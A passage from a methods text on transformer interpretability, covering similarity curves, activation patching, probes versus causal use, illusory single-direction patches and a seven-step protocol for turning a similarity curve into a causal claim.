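The values just before the end are more useful. When the model obeyed, replacing the vector after layer 25 undid at most a fifth of the suppression. Layers 26 and 27 must have reproduced most of the suppression from the instruction's tokens, the only remaining place where the instruction could have an influence. This fits Rana's analysis of the logits, in which attention in the last three layers pushed against the forbidden word.

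Rana copied vectors in only one direction. Copying from the run with the instruction into the run without it would be a stricter test of what the vector itself contains, because the second prompt has no instruction for later layers to use.

Another result from the study shows the need to check whether an internal difference also appears when the behaviour does not occur. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 percent of failures, but also in 93 percent of successes, so this difference does not explain the failures. A gap in a similarity curve needs the same check. If it is as large for pairs that produce the same output as for pairs that produce different ones, it does not explain why the outputs differ.

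### A failed search for where models reject wrong answers

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) combines similarity curves with patching. Marín took 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport and ran each one alone, with a correct answer added, and with an incorrect answer added. At every layer, Marín subtracted the question-only vector from each of the two answer vectors and compared the results.

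In six models, the cosine between these two differences fell from 1.00 at the start to between 0.65 and 0.80 in the middle layers. Their average lengths stayed within 6 percent of each other, so the correct and incorrect runs separated mainly in direction.

Marín then copied hidden states from the correct run into the incorrect one, one layer at a time. In LLaMA-2 13B, the average recovery was close to zero at all depths. In Mistral 7B, it was around 0.2, with a standard deviation of almost 1. Marín found no single layer responsible for the difference with this method, and leaves open whether the mechanism is spread over many layers or the method failed to detect a localised one.

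Even this cautious conclusion is hard to accept, because the results do not fit the stated design. Marín describes each answer as a single token. In that case, all earlier positions have the same vectors in both runs, and the last position contains the entire difference. Copying its vector at any layer, including the first, must produce exactly the output of the correct run. A recovery near zero would mean that the patch did not work. Marín excluded a third model, StableLM-2, partly because it recovered fully at every layer, but a working patch would do exactly that. (Its average recovery also exceeded 1 for some questions, which does suggest an error.)

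The answers may have been longer than one token, since the examples in the paper's appendix are whole sentences ending in full stops. Both runs would then have the same last token, which would explain why the curves start at 1.00. The earlier words of the answer would still differ, which would explain why early patches failed. But recovery should then approach 1 in the last few layers, which is hard to reconcile with an average of −0.05 over the late layers of LLaMA-2. Until someone reruns the experiment and checks the cases where the result is certain, the experiment is weak evidence for or against a localised mechanism.

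### Information that is present but not needed

In large models, researchers rarely know which information a task requires. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) avoided this problem in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* by training two-layer transformers on sequences such as "([{}])". Closing a bracket correctly requires information about which of the open brackets was opened last, but not about the depth, which is the number of open brackets.

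A linear probe identified the most recent open bracket perfectly from the hidden states, and another probe's estimates of depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. A third probe estimated the distance between brackets in the nested structure, with a correlation of 0.35.

Removing the depth direction from the hidden states had almost no effect on accuracy. To test distance, Sharma and colleagues removed different numbers of directions from the 64-dimensional vectors and compared the results with those from removing random directions. The table shows the change in accuracy, where −1 would mean a fall from 100 percent to zero.

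| Directions removed | Chosen by the distance probe | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

The random control makes the result convincing because it shows that removing even two directions can do considerable damage. The near-zero effect of removing the probe's directions is therefore not due to too weak an intervention.

By contrast, blocking the second layer's attention to the most recent open bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs of brackets by 0.967, while blocking a random connection lowered it by only 0.014. Patching gave a recovery of 0 just before the second layer's attention and 1 after it. As the paper acknowledges, the 1 follows from the architecture, so the 0 is the evidence for where the model retrieves the bracket.

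A similarity curve could therefore fall because two sequences differ in depth and so have clearly different hidden states, even though depth hardly affects the next closing bracket.

The study also shows that the same information can be important for one step and irrelevant to a later one, so "unused" has to refer to a particular step. Sharma and colleagues trained the probes on hidden states from the final block. If they removed the directions at the same point, the removal came too late to affect attention. When they removed the corresponding directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention goes, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89.

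These models are tiny, with one attention head per layer. The pattern also appeared in a simple grammar task, but in one of four training runs the model solved the task partly in a different layer. Larger models can spread the same computation in many more ways.

### Patching a single direction

Replacing a whole vector changes everything that differs between two runs at that position. To test one property, such as the country or the presence of a negation, researchers can replace only the component along a direction v of length 1:

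b′ = b + (v · a − v · b) v

The direction v should come from other pairs, for instance their average difference or the weights of a linear probe trained on them. If v is the direction of a − b for the pair itself, the formula gives b′ = a, which is the same as patching the whole vector.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. The chosen direction may combine one that varies with the property but has no effect on the output with another that can affect the output but normally doesn't change with the input.

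An example with two coordinates shows how this works. The first coordinate records the property, and the output equals the second. The two runs have the vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0), so both outputs are 0, and the model makes no use of the property. Now let v be (1, 1)/√2. The patch gives

b′ = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

and the output changes from 0 to 1. A researcher who looked only at this result would conclude that v carries the property to the output. In fact, the patch has activated a coordinate that is 0 in both normal runs.

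Patching the whole vector exposes the mistake here, because it replaces b with (1, 0) and leaves the output at 0. If patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the entire vector, the direction probably has an effect when patched that it doesn't have in normal runs. Measuring how much each component of v varies across ordinary prompts also helps, but it isn't conclusive, because a component that stays constant in one set of prompts may be active in others.

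### From a curve to a causal claim

A study that starts with a similarity curve can test for use in seven steps:

1. Decide which output the difference should affect, and set some of the pairs aside for the final test.
2. Plot the curve against a suitable baseline, together with the length of the difference part. Use it to choose layers for closer study, but do not exclude the others.
3. Multiply the gradient by the difference at every layer and position. Large values show where to patch first, while small ones are inconclusive because the gradient can be near zero in a stable region.
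4. Patch whole vectors in both directions at every position where the inputs differ. Confirm that the cases with a known result come out as expected.
5. Repeat the patches that had an effect with vectors from unrelated prompts and with random vectors of the same length.
6. Estimate a direction for the property from the first set of pairs and patch only that. Compare the effect with those of random directions and of the whole vector.
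7. Repeat the main tests on the pairs set aside, including some whose outputs do not differ. State the result for the layers, position and output tested, for example: "In these prompts, replacing the country direction at the last token after layer 20 reverses the preference between Paris and Tokyo."
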